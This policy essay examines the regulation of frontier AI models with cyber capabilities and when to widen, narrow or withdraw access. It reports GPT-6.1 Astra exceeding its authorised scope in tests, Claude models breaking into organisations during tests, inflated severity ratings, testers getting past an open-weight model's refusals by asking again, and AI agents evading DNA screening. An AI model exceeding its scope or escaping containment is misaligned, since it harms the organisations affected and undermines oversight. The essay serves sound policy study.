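For the first four months, the company needs no outside approval. California officials may not learn of the risks until three months after internal use begins, and state law lets the company specify another reasonable schedule. It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers this period, because its duties fall on companies that place a model on the European market. A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction says systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties, but a recital can't create a duty that the articles lack.

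The partner release triggers many more duties. State law treats a model as deployed once a third party can use it, so a release to 50 partners requires the same public report as a release to millions, unless the partners' main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Partners who use the model to secure their own software are plainly using it rather than evaluating it, even if the developer calls the programme an evaluation. If every partner were outside the EU, the developer could probably avoid the European duties, even though an attack using the model could still hit a European hospital.

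The public report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions. It doesn't have to name the partners, explain how the company chose them or describe how it monitors them. The partners have no obligations under the three state laws for using this model, because those laws cover only companies that train such models.

Suppose an employee of the German power company uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and three patients die. The attack is probably not a critical safety incident in any of the three states, because the employee directed it and it harmed fewer than 50 people. Under European law, serious incidents include those that lead directly or indirectly to a death, and the developer has ten days to report this one under the code.

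The audit starts at least 11 months after partners get access to the model. The company could easily have replaced the model by then, since Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview in less time. The audit may still find weak procedures that would put the next model at risk.

### Could federal law override the states?

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement saying that federal rules can override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that neither measure is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the agency can set aside state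 law.

Congress can override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let more protective state laws survive. The full revised text was still unpublished at the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Illinois's audit requirement might not survive under the bill's original wording, but it probably would under the outline if the federal law had a weaker audit requirement or none.

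More states may act before Congress does. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers. He opposes a proposed three-year federal block on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

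Under their own laws, California and New York may let developers meet an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting instead of the state's, even if the federal standard is only guidance. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates state law, so a state could make voluntary federal guidance enforceable. Illinois accepts only federal standards that also require independent audits.

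### Criticisms and replies

**Disclosure doesn't stop a dangerous release.** The law firm DLA Piper (2026) observes that the state laws favour transparency and reporting over substantive limits on development and deployment. A company could publish an alarming risk assessment and release the model the same day. Supporters can reply that disclosure gives courts, customers and legislators evidence they would otherwise lack, and that a broad power to stop releases is easy to misuse. Commerce's order against Anthropic in June illustrates that danger.

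The reply works for risks that build up slowly. It doesn't help when agents break into another company within days, and it leaves the states few options if a developer decides a fine is worth paying. Both concerns could be met by a narrower power, such as letting a court pause a release if the attorney general shows that the developer broke its own framework.

**Companies pay their own auditors.** An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Even a respected non-profit can depend on the company it investigates. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free.

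Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. The lead auditor must sign the report and disclose conflicts of interest. Under SB 813, California will also develop procedures for revoking a verifier's designation over conflicts of interest. These rules offer protection, but the developer still chooses the auditor. Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the law. It could also use fees to pay for audits and assign the auditors itself, which would remove most of the conflict.

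**Compliance costs favour large firms.** Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argues that inconsistent state rules hurt smaller businesses most. CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it does not show what these three laws cost.

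The three laws largely avoid this problem, because a start-up that builds on somebody else's model has no duties under them. A developer can also meet all three reporting deadlines by following the shortest one. The cost is more noticeable for a company just above the revenue threshold. If compliance cost $2 million a year, an invented figure, it would equal 0.4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01% for one earning $20 billion. This disadvantage is modest compared with the cost of training a model of this size. Small firms would face a larger risk if every state wrote its own definitions, which California, New York and Illinois have so far mostly avoided doing.

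## Widening, narrowing or withdrawing access

Restricting access to a model gives defenders who have it time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get an equally capable model that nobody controls. The benefit depends on how soon others offer the same ability without restrictions and how much defenders repair before then.

### How long the head start lasts

An open-weight model with the same ability ends the head start, because anyone can run it without safeguards. To estimate the lag, researchers take an open-weight model's test score and count the months since a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI did this with its Capabilities Index, which measures overall ability, and found that leading open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

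A model's overall ability may not track its skill at hacking, which UK AISI measured separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before. On the practice network The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. This range understates how far V4-Pro lagged on the network, where it fell short of a model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking.

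Later estimates are at the longer end of that range. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn an estimate of four months into nearly eight. Defenders should still plan for the short end, because they lose little by being ready early but are exposed if they are late.

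None of these figures measures how long it takes to copy a large advance. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the advance that Mythos Preview made in April 2026. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 in joint tests by AISI and CAISI but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

A rival company could also end the head start with a closed model. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those developers could release them without safeguards against misuse. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that most assessments put China slightly less than a year away from having such models, if it doesn't have them already.

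A defender's head start begins only when it gets access, so the organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June had already missed almost two months. If the full head start was four months, they had about half of it left.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Defenders know of 10,000 flaws and fix 1,200 a month. The number still open after t months is

open flaws = N − r × t

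where N is the number at the start and r is the number fixed each month. After four months, 5,200 flaws remain open, and after seven months, 1,600. The difference between the two ends of AISI's range is therefore 3,600 open flaws. At this pace, defenders would need a little over eight months to finish.

The example is more realistic if it includes newly found flaws and the time users take to install fixes. If people find 300 new flaws a month, the list shrinks by only 900 a month, which leaves 6,400 open after four months and 3,700 after seven. If instead there are no new flaws but every user takes 40 days to install a fix, then by the end of the four months users have installed only the fixes released in roughly the first 2.7 months, and they are still exposed to about 6,800 flaws.

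The order in which defenders fix flaws matters as much as their speed. If 1,000 of the flaws account for most of the danger, defenders who fix those first will remove most of it within a month. A restriction on access can then serve its purpose even if most of the flaws are still unfixed.

### How many reported flaws have been fixed

The best public figures come from Anthropic's work on open-source software. A security mailing list post archived by Openwall (2026) preserves the May figures from the company's public dashboard, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

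| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100, so the list grew, whereas in the invented example it gets shorter. At that pace, maintainers would patch about 400 flaws in four months and 700 in seven, and they would need almost four years to clear the existing 4,458, even if nobody reported another.

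Critics cite a lower number. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counts entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as "fixed", while the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number better measures how many flaws maintainers have fixed. Both VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, and Cornelißen, who runs a small scanning service, have a commercial interest in the subject.

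VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and it doubts that such flaws help attackers much. This is only weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated. The number could be low because maintainers fixed flaws before attackers learned of them, which would mean the programme worked. It also excludes any flaws that attackers discovered by themselves, since those wouldn't be credited to Anthropic.

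The dashboard leaves out what Glasswing partners repair in their own products, where the repair record is probably better. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code scanner used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers patched in the whole period the dashboard covers. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that companies scanning their own code can repair it without waiting for a volunteer.

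The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic's ledger addresses part of this complaint by publishing a digital fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can later check that the company hasn't altered the details. Until Anthropic publishes those details, outsiders still have to take the finding itself on trust.

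### What slows repair

Findings must be checked before they are reported, and most never get past that step. By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 by this route. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic admits that it hasn't had the capacity to report many confirmed flaws. These deserve the most attention because the people who could fix them don't know they exist.

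Anthropic has sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for everything. This leaves the checking to the maintainers, who have the least time for it. Daniel Stenberg of curl received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 he analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and 6 were minor.

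Inflated severity ratings make it harder to fix the worst flaws first, because maintainers have to work out the real order themselves. Cornelißen relays an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Somebody then has to write the fix, and some important open-source projects have a handful of unpaid maintainers, or none. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported. The average presumably covers only completed repairs, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

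Installing patches adds a further delay. Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat, which sells supported open-source software, estimates that the largest US companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw, as quoted in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026).

Wider access will speed up repairs if they are slow because defenders can't use the model. But if nobody has time to read the reports, wider access will produce more unread reports, and prolonging the restriction will yield only about 100 patches a month. Funding reviewers and maintainers would help more than either widening access or prolonging the restriction. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*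 (2026) reports that the fund consists of credits, which can pay for a model to draft repairs but not for maintainers' time.

### Should anyone publish the weights?

The arguments for open weights are strong for most models. Researchers can examine the model and repeat one another's experiments, which a hosted service often prevents. AISI does some of its safety research on open-weight models. A hospital can run the model on its own computers, so patient data never leaves the building. Users can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and no supplier can change it or switch it off. That last argument became more persuasive after a US government order led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide in June 2026.

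Open-weight models can also be cheap to use. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a practice network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lower prices help criminals as much as they help small security teams.

The case against publishing a model that can break into well-defended systems is that its developer can't monitor, repair or recall the copies people download. Toh and Jain add that tests of the published model don't carry over to the versions people make from it. Someone can retrain the model, connect it to attack tools and pass it on, and nobody has to test the result.

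The safeguards in recent open-weight models give little reassurance. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Kimi K3 helped with exploits and offensive operations without refusing.

Removing dangerous material from the training data works better but can be partly undone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further on such viruses.

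Defenders of openness note that Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2 during the July break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who finds this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The repair figures support Papadatos's point about speed. Hugging Face needed an open-weight model only because hosted ones had refused to help, so better access to hosted models for vetted users would meet part of that need.

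The danger added by publishing a model depends on what people can already download. Publishing one no better at hacking than GLM-5.3, which is already available, adds little danger. The first developer to publish a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would make every other developer's restrictions at that level ineffective. That developer should wait until repairs are well advanced because, unlike a delay of a few months, publication can't be reversed. Governments have limited power to enforce such a wait, because the leading open-weight models come from China. The voluntary US review reportedly doesn't cover open models.

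### When everyone has the ability

Vetting users of a restricted model protects very little once an unrestricted model can do the same work. Protection then has to come from downstream defences like those Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, which work whichever model an attacker uses.

For software, this mainly means shortening the time between finding a flaw and installing the fix. CSIS wants the US government to act as a clearinghouse that ranks flaws by urgency, and wants Congress to fund help for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. Red Hat and IBM have announced Project Lightwell, a $5 billion effort to find flaws and distribute tested fixes. Chainguard, a software security company, has committed $50 million and 100 engineers, and hopes to become the maintainer of last resort for neglected projects.

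Organisations won't patch everything in time, so they also need defences that don't depend on any single patch. A second login factor, stricter default settings and complete logs limit what an intruder can do with an unpatched flaw.

Biology needs a different defence, because people can't patch the human body. The best place for a check is DNA synthesis, where a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each sequence with known dangerous ones and refuse orders that match. The check applies whether the customer used a restricted model, an open-weight one or a textbook. It also targets the physical part of the work, which is harder. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI so far helps much more with digital tasks than with laboratory work.

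Many screening systems look for DNA sequences that resemble known hazards, so they can miss a sequence that does the same thing but looks quite different. AI makes this weakness worse because models can design such sequences. In one set of tests, every AI agent did better than the median human expert on tasks that included evading screening. Some users can also avoid ordering DNA from a company by making it on small laboratory machines. Screeners therefore need to predict what a sequence would do, as well as check what it resembles and who is ordering it. Makers of the machines could build in the same checks.

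The reasons for restricting a model's biological abilities last longer than the reasons for restricting its cyber abilities. With months of work, engineers can permanently fix hundreds of flaws in a browser. Researchers can improve screening or advance a vaccine in the same time, but that doesn't make people immune to a new pathogen. A developer could therefore reasonably open a model's cyber functions while keeping its biological ones restricted.

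### Signs for changing access

| Decision | Sign | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Widen | Open-weight models match the restricted model on several relevant tests | The restriction now mainly holds back defenders |
| Widen | Safeguards pass a test that the developer set in advance | The public can use the model without getting its most dangerous functions |
| Widen | Qualified defenders are waiting and have staff to repair what they find | Lack of access is what limits repair |
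| Narrow | Someone gets past the safeguards and gains more than existing tools offer | The developer needs time to fix the affected function |
| Narrow | Approved accounts are stolen, resold or used for undeclared work | Vetting has failed for some group of users |
| Withdraw | The model exceeds its instructions in realistic tests or in use, and other controls don't reliably stop it | Even honest users can cause harm with it |
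| Withdraw | The developer can't see what the model is doing or can't stop it | No other safeguard can be trusted |

Developers should widen access in steps, with enough time between them to notice misuse. Anthropic took such a step in August when it decided to run Mythos 5 inside its code scanner, which gave more companies the model's findings while keeping direct access limited to a few. Developers have to narrow access faster, but they can usually limit the change to one function or group of users. As with a safety case, they should say beforehand which results would trigger each decision.

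### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was dropping its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

This matches the sign for withdrawal based on a model's own behaviour. Limiting the model to vetted customers would not have solved the problem. The decision also caused users little disruption, since they kept GPT-6 Astra, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by early December. Defenders did not lose a tool they had come to depend on, unlike when the government order cut off Mythos 5.

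Cancelling a release doesn't stop a company from running the model internally, so the test results that led to the cancellation should also have led to tighter limits on any internal use.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic had promised to pause development of a model if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that promise from its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in a version effective 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

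The company's reason was that if a careful developer stops while its competitors continue, the least careful of them will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its influence and its ability to study the best models. This is the head-start argument applied to development, since a pause by a company one month ahead of its rivals delays the dangerous ability by only about a month.

Critics reply that a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, and the new condition cancels the promise in that case. Every leading company can say that a rival is close behind, so under this rule none of them would pause. Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

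The signs that access should be withdrawn partly support the critics. Anthropic's reasoning is sound for abilities that a rival will soon sell anyway, but it doesn't apply to harm that a company's own model causes through poor containment, as when Claude models broke into three organisations during tests. Pausing prevents that harm whatever competitors do. A better rule would let a company consider its rivals when deciding whether to release an ability, but not when deciding whether to keep running a model it can't control.

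Anthropic later acted more cautiously than the new wording requires. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April and paused some of its riskier training in August. But nobody could have forced it to do either. A binding pledge would need an outside enforcer. California can fine developers that break their own frameworks, but that isn't enough, because a developer can rewrite its framework first.
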